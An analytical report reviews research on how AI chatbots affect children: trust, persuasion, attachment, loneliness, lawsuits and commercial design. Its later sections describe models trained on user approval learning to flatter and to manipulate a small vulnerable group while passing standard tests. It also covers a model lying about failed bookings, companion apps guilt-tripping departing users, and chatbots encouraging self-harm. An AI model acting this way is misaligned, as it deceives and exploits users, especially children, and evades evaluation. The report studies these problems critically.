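*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes preschoolers' preference for learning from people who have been right before. This is a sensible strategy, but it could fail with a chatbot, even if no one intends it to. A 10-year-old can check that the chatbot spells and multiplies correctly, and may then trust what it says about a war she has never heard of.

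Whether children trust a machine more than a person seems to depend on age. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (*Shall I Trust You?*, 2020) had preschool and school-age children play with a human or a robot, and found no substantial overall difference in trust. But according to Pusceddu and colleagues, who review this research, 3-year-olds lean towards trusting the human and 7-year-olds the robot. In an earlier experiment by Pusceddu's team, pupils playing a strategy game rarely took a robot's advice, especially after it had made a mistake.

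What adults tell children about a machine also affects how much children trust it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one robot could think and remember, another could feel love and sadness, and a third could feel hunger and pain. On factual questions, children trusted the thinking robot over the loving one. On social questions they had no such preference, although they thought the loving robot was nicer.

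So a child may trust a chatbot on facts because it seems clever, and ask it for help with a quarrel because it seems kind. Most chatbots seem both clever and kind. The result also supports New York's ban on chatbots claiming human emotions, because telling these children that a robot had feelings changed how they saw it.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying children with modern chatbots. In the study, 115 pupils aged 7 to 18 built their own chatbots and adjusted settings such as how confident the chatbots sounded. Pupils under 14 chose higher confidence than older pupils, who were more likely to make their chatbots explain their own limits.

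Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose. One child who built two chatbots argued that both were "pretty trustworthy", including the one that gave wrong answers, because they did what they were meant to do. This is a reasonable view of trust, since people trust smoke alarms in the same sense. But a child who judges somebody else's chatbot this way needs to know what that person meant it to do.

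Ozturk and colleagues also cite an experiment in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. A company could therefore make its chatbot less likely to mislead children by having it admit doubt, but the younger pupils' choices suggest they prefer one that sounds sure.

### From adults and robots to children and chatbots

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people under 18 change their opinions after talking with a modern chatbot. Estimates of the effect on children therefore have to start from research on adults, robots and dolls, and how far that research can be trusted as a guide depends on the child's age.

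The adult results are a fair guide to how older teenagers would respond. It would be surprising if a method that shifted British adults' views by 9 points had no effect on 17-year-olds, who read and argue in much the same way.

The adult results could overstate or understate how much AI systems persuade younger children. Children know less, so they have fewer facts to argue back with. There is a hint of this effect in the 2026 experiments, where the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among adults who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the AI systems won by writing long messages full of claims, and an 8-year-old may not finish reading a 294-word message. A talking toy doesn't require the child to read, but it can't deliver facts nearly as fast as text.

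Adults in these experiments also began with an opinion, and the researchers measured how far it moved, but a child often has no opinion yet. If she asks a chatbot who started a war, its answer may be the first she has heard, and she will judge later versions against it. No experiment on adults measures the effect of a first answer. Chatbots could influence children more than the adult figures suggest, or a child could forget the answer by the next morning because she never cared much about it.

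The robot experiments can't show whether chatbots change what children believe. A chatbot on a phone has no body, and a child usually talks with one at a time, whereas the children in Vollmer's Plymouth experiment faced three robots that agreed with one another. Nobody contradicted those robots, but teachers, parents and friends do contradict chatbots.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that chatbots can change some children's beliefs, but the size of the effect can't yet be estimated. Multiplying the effect found in adults by ten million children would only produce a guess. The lack of experiments on children is not evidence of safety either, because AI systems changed the beliefs of adults, who have more knowledge to help them resist persuasion.

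### Who chooses the content

If chatbots can shift children's beliefs, it matters who chooses the direction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI company could tilt public debate by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Adults can switch to a rival product or stop using a chatbot when they get bored, which limits the company's power. A school can remove both limits by giving every pupil the same chatbot and requiring them to use it.

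In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Much of what pupils ask a tutor has nothing to do with politics, and a good tutor could help them a great deal. But the main reason to expect smaller effects outside experiments is that people can choose not to listen, and a pupil whose history teacher assigns a chatbot can't easily do that.

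Such a plan also divides responsibility between the government, which chooses the product, and the company, which writes its hidden instructions and can change them overnight. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A ministry that approves a textbook knows that its text will be the same next term. For similar assurance about a chatbot, it would need a contract that requires the company to report changes, and someone to test the new version.

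Political content can also reach children without any school or parent choosing it. American parents could buy Miiloo, a talking toy for small children from the Chinese company Miriat. NBC News reported in December 2025 that the toy told testers Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, which is the Chinese government's position. It also scolded them for comparing China's leader, Xi Jinping, to Winnie the Pooh.

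The report doesn't show that any child came to believe this, or that anyone at the toy company planned it. A toy built on another firm's language model inherits any political positions the model has learned, and the toy company may not discover them until a child or a reporter asks the toy about those topics.

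## Whether children become attached, and whether attachment harms them

A child can become attached to a chatbot without being persuaded of anything. Whether children become attached to AI systems and whether attachment harms them are separate questions, though some campaigners treat attachment as a harm in itself. There is decent evidence that some teenagers become attached, but the evidence on harm is mixed and comes mostly from adults.

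### Warm replies and plain ones

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how a chatbot's way of speaking affects young teenagers. The researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, through an online research platform. Ninety percent of the children had used ChatGPT, and 58 percent had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika.

Each child and parent read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored the student's ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and made them almost equal in length. The chatbot gives similar advice in both, and each ends with the student planning to speak to the group the next day.

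The relational chatbot wrote that it hated what had happened, cared, and was proud of the student. It promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other chatbot, which Kim and colleagues call transparent, explained that AI doesn't experience feelings. Its replies were also kind, but they talked about what many students feel and what research shows.

Of the children who chose one or both chatbots, 67 percent preferred the relational one, 14 percent preferred the transparent one, and 19 percent liked both equally. When the 27 children who wanted to chat with neither and the four who weren't sure are included, the share who preferred the relational chatbot falls to about 60 percent.

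Parents choosing for their child were more cautious. Twenty-nine percent preferred the transparent chatbot, but 53 percent still preferred the relational one, a style that New York's new law would probably forbid because the chatbot claims to have feelings.

The children rated each chatbot on five-point scales. They felt the relational chatbot was emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8) and more like a human (4.0 against 3.3). They also liked it more and trusted it slightly more.

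The children probably found the warmer, relational chatbot somewhat more helpful than the transparent one. They gave it an average helpfulness score of 4.29, against 3.88 for the transparent one, a wider gap than the one for trust. The gap was not statistically significant in Kim and colleagues' model, which could adjust for a child's age, gender and parents' education. Given how much the ratings varied, it would have been significant in a direct comparison of the two averages. The results therefore only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the children found both styles similarly helpful, which would mean a company could drop the claims of friendship without making its chatbot seem much less helpful.

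The researchers also examined which children preferred the relational style. They used standard questionnaires on which the average American child scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Children who preferred the relational chatbot scored 46.6 for the quality of their family relationships, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. They scored 51.3 for anxiety, against 44.9, and they were also more stressed. Their friendships were weaker than those of children who liked both chatbots. Neither depressive symptoms nor social isolation differed reliably between the groups.

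The children who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as the average American child, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were much calmer than average. Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. That is a fair comparison between the two groups, but it can mislead readers into thinking that the children who preferred the relational chatbot were unusually anxious.

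None of the children talked with either chatbot. They gave a first impression of someone else's conversation, and a single question measured emotional closeness. The experiment therefore can't show that any child became attached, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't directly show emotional reliance. They cite earlier experiments in which children who met a robot in person felt less close to it, and trusted it less, when it said that it lacked human psychological capacities. This kind of openness therefore seems to weaken a bond when children meet a machine in person, as well as when they judge someone else's conversation with one.

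### Teenagers who write about their attachment

Two studies of Reddit posts come closer to showing attachment as teenagers experience it. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes the first, which appeared in April 2026. The researchers analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17 and wrote about depending on Character.AI.

About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used Character.AI for emotional or psychological support, for example when lonely or distressed. Many described use that began as helpful or harmless and became hard to give up. Some teenagers said they had lost sleep, struggled at school or damaged relationships.

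The researchers looked for six signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addictions. The signs include withdrawal (such as feeling sad or incomplete without the chatbot) and relapse (quitting and then going back). All six appeared in the 318 posts, though no single teenager necessarily showed all of them.

Two of the same researchers and another colleague then ran a much larger search in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and scored them for relevant words, giving extra points when certain kinds appeared together, such as words about attachment and distress. This left 9,884 posts. They then used an AI model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. After further filtering, they had 17,053 quotations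 from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody verified any writer's age. The researchers had also told the model to favour quotations about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping.

The quotations still varied widely. Some users described comfort, a chance to explore their identity, or practice for difficult conversations with people. Others wrote about emotional dependence and about chatbots taking the place of friends. Changes to an app or a temporary outage could upset people who relied on it. Users could feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even when they knew the companion was artificial. A notice saying "I am an AI" may therefore correct a child's beliefs about a chatbot without ending her attachment to it.

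These posts are good evidence that attachment and dependence both occur among teenagers. We can't tell from them how common either is, because the researchers searched for posts about the problem. Dividing 3,930 posts by 895,600 (0.4 percent) doesn't give the rate of attachment either, because many attached teenagers never post about it and the larger number includes posts by people of all ages on all sorts of subjects.

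### AI companions and loneliness

In the largest recent survey on the subject, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Of these, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 33 percent had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

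People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. In most countries, they most often rated the friendship's quality as medium, but almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated it high, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

The survey has some weaknesses as evidence about children. Its 33 percent figure covers all respondents, including adults up to age 22. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), the researchers drew random samples in only two countries. In the other 14, they used online samples that may not represent all young people. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work.

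The link with loneliness has at least three possible explanations. AI companions may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Loneliness may lead people to use AI companions. Or something else, such as an unhappy home, may make people lonely and make them want an AI companion. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their findings which explanation is right.

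An invented example shows how an outside cause can create the whole pattern. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers live in unhappy homes. Of those 200, 50 percent are lonely and 50 percent use an AI companion. Of the other 800, 10 percent are lonely and 25 percent use a companion. Suppose the companion has no effect on anyone, so that within each kind of home, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. Overall, 23 percent of users would be lonely, compared with 16 percent of non-users. In a survey without questions about home life, the companion would look harmful.

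Gallup did ask about home life. Young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite circumstances. This makes it plausible that home life explains the loneliness of AI users, though it doesn't prove it. A study of that loneliness would be hard to trust if it didn't account for home life.

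Other one-off surveys have the same problem, and their findings differ. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes research on long-term companion users in which emotional attachment was associated with lower loneliness and better well-being. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a study of young adults found more depression and anxiety among those who used AI for emotional support, and less among those who used it to learn. Both groups used the same sort of technology, so the difference may be partly due to what led them to use it.

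### Whether the loneliness came first

Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people twice. Suppose two girls use chatbots equally in January, but one is lonelier. If she uses them more than the other girl by December, loneliness may have led to chatbot use. If instead the girls are equally lonely in January but one uses chatbots more, and she is the lonelier one by December, chatbot use may have led to loneliness. Researchers make both comparisons statistically, across everyone in the study.

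*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Moen's summary in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), an article for an app company, people who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more. Chatbot use and loneliness could therefore reinforce each other in adults.

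The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported the study under a headline saying that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The headline mentions only the effect of chatbot use on loneliness, not the reverse, and treats it as proven. The researchers tracked major life events, which helps rule out some outside causes. But a long quarrel at home could still lead someone to use a chatbot in January and make her lonelier by December, even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

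A second study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up their AI companionship tended to have less contact with people and lower well-being, which fits the fear that chatbots displace friends. However, the 63 percent who didn't answer the second survey may differ from those who did. The study also measured continued chatbot use at the same time as final well-being, so an unhappy year could have caused people to keep using the app.

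There is much less research of this kind on adolescents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews one study of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health later. Kim and colleagues suggest that anxious or depressed young teenagers may turn to technology for company or escape and then come to depend on it.

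That result supports the view that distress comes first, and it is more relevant to children than the larger study of adults. But it comes from a single study, which measured dependence on AI in general rather than friendship with a chatbot. Even if distress does come first, that would not make the products safe. If distressed children are the most likely to become dependent, they will be overrepresented among a companion app's users, and the app's replies will matter more than they would for an average group of children.

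### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people who choose to use a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. Chance decides who gets one, so lonely people and people from unhappy homes should end up in roughly equal numbers in the groups with and without a chatbot.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 adults either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

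This is evidence against the idea that chatbots quickly make most adults lonely or addicted, but it is weaker evidence against small effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. It would probably miss a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which could still matter across ten million children and would take about 3,100 participants to detect. The study also lasted only three weeks, whereas a teenager might keep up a friendship with a chatbot for a year.

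Averages can also hide differences between people. Participants who wanted more social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. The word-game group showed no such pattern.

Another experiment compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a human stranger. Among students at the University of British Columbia, conversations with peers reduced loneliness by about 9 percent and conversations with a chatbot by about 2 percent, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). So a chatbot may do a lonely student no harm, and may be better than nothing if she has no classmate to talk to, but it may still be a poor choice if she does.

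JCOTS, the Virginia commission, reports a larger experiment in which researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those whose chatbots agreed with them uncritically found later dealings with people more effortful and were less satisfied with their social lives. This supports Neugnot-Cerioli's worry that agreeable chatbots could make ordinary friendships harder for adolescents, although it wasn't a study of adolescents. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, however, nearly 40 percent of teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised social skills with AI and then used them in real life. That figure depends on teenagers judging their own progress.

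No published trial appears to have assigned children to use an AI companion for months. Researchers would find it hard to justify one if they suspected the companion was harmful. The adult trials can't substitute for a trial with children, because a 13-year-old is still learning how to make up after a quarrel, which most adults have practiced for years.

### What lawsuits can establish

Surveys and trials measure what happens across many people, while a lawsuit concerns particular people and may include a complete record of what a chatbot wrote to a child. Such a case can show a serious failure even if the average user comes to no harm.

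In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character, that it drew him into sexual conversations, and that the product contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. Judges must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that her allegations would support those claims if she could prove them.

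The company settled the case in January 2026. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. A court would have to test both accounts against the full record.

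On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement saying that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The statement was about the product in general, and OpenAI did not concede that it was responsible for Adam's death. But a child who treats a chatbot as a confidant is likely to have very long conversations with it, so these safeguards would fail the most attached children first.

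The records in such cases are much better evidence than the fact that a child used a chatbot. More than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a typical year, and about 64 percent of that age group use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, several hundred of those who die each year would have used one. A transcript in which a chatbot tells a child to hide her feelings from her parents can't be dismissed as coincidence in the same way, though it doesn't show what she would have done without the chatbot.

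JCOTS describes a study of such records outside the courts, in which researchers read more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 percent. The researchers chose the 19 because they reported harm, so these percentages don't apply to users in general, but they do show that chatbots have given dangerous replies to people in crisis.

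Companion chatbots seem to handle crises worse than general-purpose ones. JCOTS also reports a 2025 test in which researchers posed as adolescents facing emergencies such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for companion chatbots. A child who has come to rely on a companion chatbot may therefore turn to it in an emergency, when a general-purpose one would be more likely to respond well.

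Eight states and Texas filed their own suits over chatbots in October 2026. Their complaints also consist of allegations, but a state can usually sue a company for misleading consumers without proving that its product caused a particular death. A state can also seek internal company records during the case, so these suits could eventually produce evidence about many children instead of one.

Social media companies have already lost cases of this sort. JCOTS describes a $375 million verdict that New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. These findings carry more weight than allegations or settlements because someone independent has heard both sides. But they concern social media rather than AI systems, and a finding that a design injured one person doesn't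 establish how it affects other people.

### Virginia's judgement on the evidence

JCOTS reviewed this research for Virginia's legislators in August 2026 and found little scientific evidence of "generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. The evidence on minors is especially limited.

The commission says harms are hard to establish because many studies are small or use unrepresentative samples, and most cover only a short period. The products also keep changing, so a result from 2022 may not apply to the same chatbot in 2024. Benefits are just as hard to establish. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but by three months the benefit was negligible.

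JCOTS recommends legislation, even though people who favour restraint could quote that conclusion. It finds growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, and it thinks the worst individual cases are serious enough to act on. It also points to social media, where legislators waited for science that is still unsettled while companies kept much of the relevant data to themselves.

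JCOTS supports this by citing advice about social media that researchers gave the British government. One of them had earlier reviewed more than 80 studies and found only a small negative link between digital technology and adolescents' well-being. The researchers still advised that extreme harm to some children justified a response, because governments have often changed the rules for other unsafe products based on individual injuries.

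That argument supports some rules better than others. Legislators have enough evidence to require chatbots to respond safely to a suicidal child, because some chatbots have failed to do so. To ban AI companionship for every child because it damages friendships, they would need evidence about children who are not in crisis. The studies of adults give grounds for concern, but the one study that followed adolescents found no sign that dependence on AI worsened their mental health.

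## Whether commercial design steers children's behaviour

A chatbot may flatter a lonely child or beg her to stay because its maker made a mistake or because the behaviour is profitable. People who favour restraint tend to see the behaviour as a fault the company can fix, while those who want bans or outside scrutiny tend to think the profit incentive will bring it back in a new form after each fix. There is evidence for both views, but almost none of it comes from children.

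### How approval can teach flattery

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she read her best friend's private messages and asks whether that was wrong. The chatbot could answer that anyone would have done the same, or that her worry makes sense but she owes her friend an apology. Suppose also that 6 percent of users press thumbs-up after the first kind of reply and 5 percent after the second.

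Training software can treat each thumbs-up as a reward, a number it is designed to increase. It adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded kind of reply slightly more likely, then collects new reactions and repeats. If each round multiplied the odds of a flattering reply by 1.2, a model that flattered half its users at the start would flatter 86 percent of them after ten rounds, without anyone at the company having asked for it. In practice, developers also reward qualities such as accuracy and safety, which can slow or stop the drift.

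A company can reward long conversations in the same way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, conversations grew up to 70 percent longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. The researchers assumed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves, but a high score could also mean that a user found it hard to stop.

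Meta tried something similar with the hearts that users can give its assistant's replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them. Its tone became "more positive and bubbly", but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so this training also pushes a model to refuse less often.

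When the model was trained too heavily to earn hearts from users, it began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart as they sign off. The Meta team treated this as a fault and advised balancing hearts against other goals. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so a small and perhaps unusual group of users could affect how the chatbot talks to everyone.

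Approval may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Training on sample conversations had already raised one model's sycophancy score on a test of personal advice from 53 to 84 percent. The study did not cover training on reactions from a product's own users, so it doesn't rule out that the methods Meta and Chai tried encourage flattery. But it suggests that developers teach flattery through the examples they choose, and can't blame it all on what users like.

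### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A system trained on approval can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI model. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and the users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

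The researchers then arranged for only 2 percent of users to reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions implied that the 2 percent were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. Nobody had told the model to look for vulnerable people. It earned the most reward by telling users apart, because some approved of encouragement and others disapproved.

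If an AI system manipulated 2% of its ten million child users, a check of its average behaviour could miss what happened to those 200,000 children. Manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another setting, the model lied to users about failed travel bookings. When the researchers filtered out the lies, it learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

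The experiment involved no real users, and the model was far weaker than current ones. It shows that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but not that it has happened in a commercial product. If it happened with children, anxious children might be affected most. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the children who preferred a chatbot that claimed to care were more anxious than those who preferred a plainer one. Training on children's approval could therefore teach a system to claim affection mainly when a child seems anxious.

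### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users as an extra reward. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

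Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But none of the company's tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the same post, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

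The quick withdrawal supports the view that sycophancy is a fault, because OpenAI didn't want this much of it. The decision to launch fits the incentive view better, since users' approval outweighed the doubts of the company's own experts. The flattery was easy to notice, but a change that affected only 2 percent of users might have produced too few complaints for anyone to act on.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back models that behave badly, even if users like them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy.

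### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy remains common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. They sent 60 messages about decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Every model gave more arguments for the choice the user was leaning towards than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

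Other tests give lower figures. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models scored at or near zero on older kinds of sycophancy test, which the researchers took as a sign that the tests had become too easy. Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. Conlon and Schwardmann used companies' interfaces for software developers, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that replies there can differ in sycophancy from those in the ordinary app, which most children use.

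Companies gain from flattery only if users want it. In the Stanford experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), flattery made adults less willing to repair a quarrel. But the participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than a franker one and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that companies have "perverse incentives" to leave flattery in place.

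Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite. Their 1,500 participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But their study compared a lot of flattery with the usual amount, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with frankness. Both results make sense if users like roughly the current amount of flattery. Companies would then gain little by adding more and might lose users by removing it, which would also explain why the level has stayed flat.

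In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, ordinary sycophantic advice brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, rather than pushing them further towards their first inclination. The researchers suggest that people learn to allow for the flattery and still pick up useful information. It is not known whether 12-year-olds make the same allowance.

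### When users say goodbye

Companion apps have a particular opportunity to influence users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user. After four exchanges, it said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether they were manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

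| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37 percent leaves out Flourish. With all six apps, it is 31 percent.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without pleading, so the other companies either chose the pleading or failed to remove it, but it doesn't show that the desire for profit caused the pleading. Chai had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest share of pleading replies among the other five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular invented characters, some of whom may have been written as possessive.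 That might explain the pleading on those three apps, but not on Replika, which offers a single supportive companion.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults (average age 42) chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

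All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell, after which people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline claim of "up to 14×" more engagement therefore amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

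Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and some people answered the pushier messages because they were angry. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

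All the participants were adults, so the effect on children is a guess. A 9-year-old who has learned not to walk away while someone is talking might find it harder to leave than an adult does. Or she might close the app without saying goodbye, as many adults do. In three sets of real conversations the researchers checked, only 12 to 23 percent included a goodbye.

### Toys that object when play stops

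In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that some of the talking AI toys it tested also acted dismayed when the testers said they had to go. The testers were adults and tried only a few toys, so the results don't show how often this happens or whether children play longer because of it.

A company that sells a toy once earns nothing from another ten minutes of play, unless it also sells a subscription or hopes to sell the family another toy. So if a toy acts dismayed when a child leaves, the cause may be its language model or an instruction to be affectionate, rather than a plan to prolong play. A 4-year-old who thinks her bear is sad will feel just as bad about leaving it either way. But if nobody planned the behaviour, the company has little reason to keep it once someone complains.

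### Marketing to young people

Companies also use AI to sell other products to young people. Kopp (2026) describes several examples in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American group that campaigns on privacy and children's media. The clothing company Mango used AI to generate a whole campaign for its teenage range. The cosmetics brand e.l.f., whose main customers include teenage girls, invited people to upload a selfie, then used AI to analyse their colouring and give them a personal page of products to buy. L'Oréal put an AI beauty adviser on WhatsApp that scans selfies and remembers earlier conversations.

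Coca-Cola created an AI Santa Claus that asked people about their holiday memories and made each of them a branded snow globe. More than a million people in 43 markets used it in three weeks. The terms required users to be at least 13, but Coca-Cola and its partner Microsoft promoted the campaign by describing parents watching "their children's amazement".

The campaigns are documented. Kopp's broader claim, that a single system learns what influences each child and uses it to sell to them, rests more on inference. Kopp argues that when Meta's or Google's software picks the people most likely to respond to an advertisement, this "functions as susceptibility assessment regardless of what the platform calls it". That fairly describes what such software could do, but it isn't evidence that a company rates individual children's weaknesses. The campaigns also don't show that AI persuaded children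 to buy more than ordinary advertising would have.

Kopp also counts seven of nine large AI companies as "confirmed or likely" to place advertisements in AI chats, use chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. That count combines known and suspected practices and covers users of all ages.

### Advertising inside chatbots

The main companies have different rules on advertising to minors. In January 2026, OpenAI announced its first test of advertisements in ChatGPT and said it would not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom its software judged to be. It also ruled out advertisements beside conversations about health, mental health or politics. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising, and it requires users to be adults.

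Google has said since 2021 that it does not personalise advertisements for users it knows to be under 18. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see. Under a 2023 rule, however, advertisers can target teenagers only by age and location.

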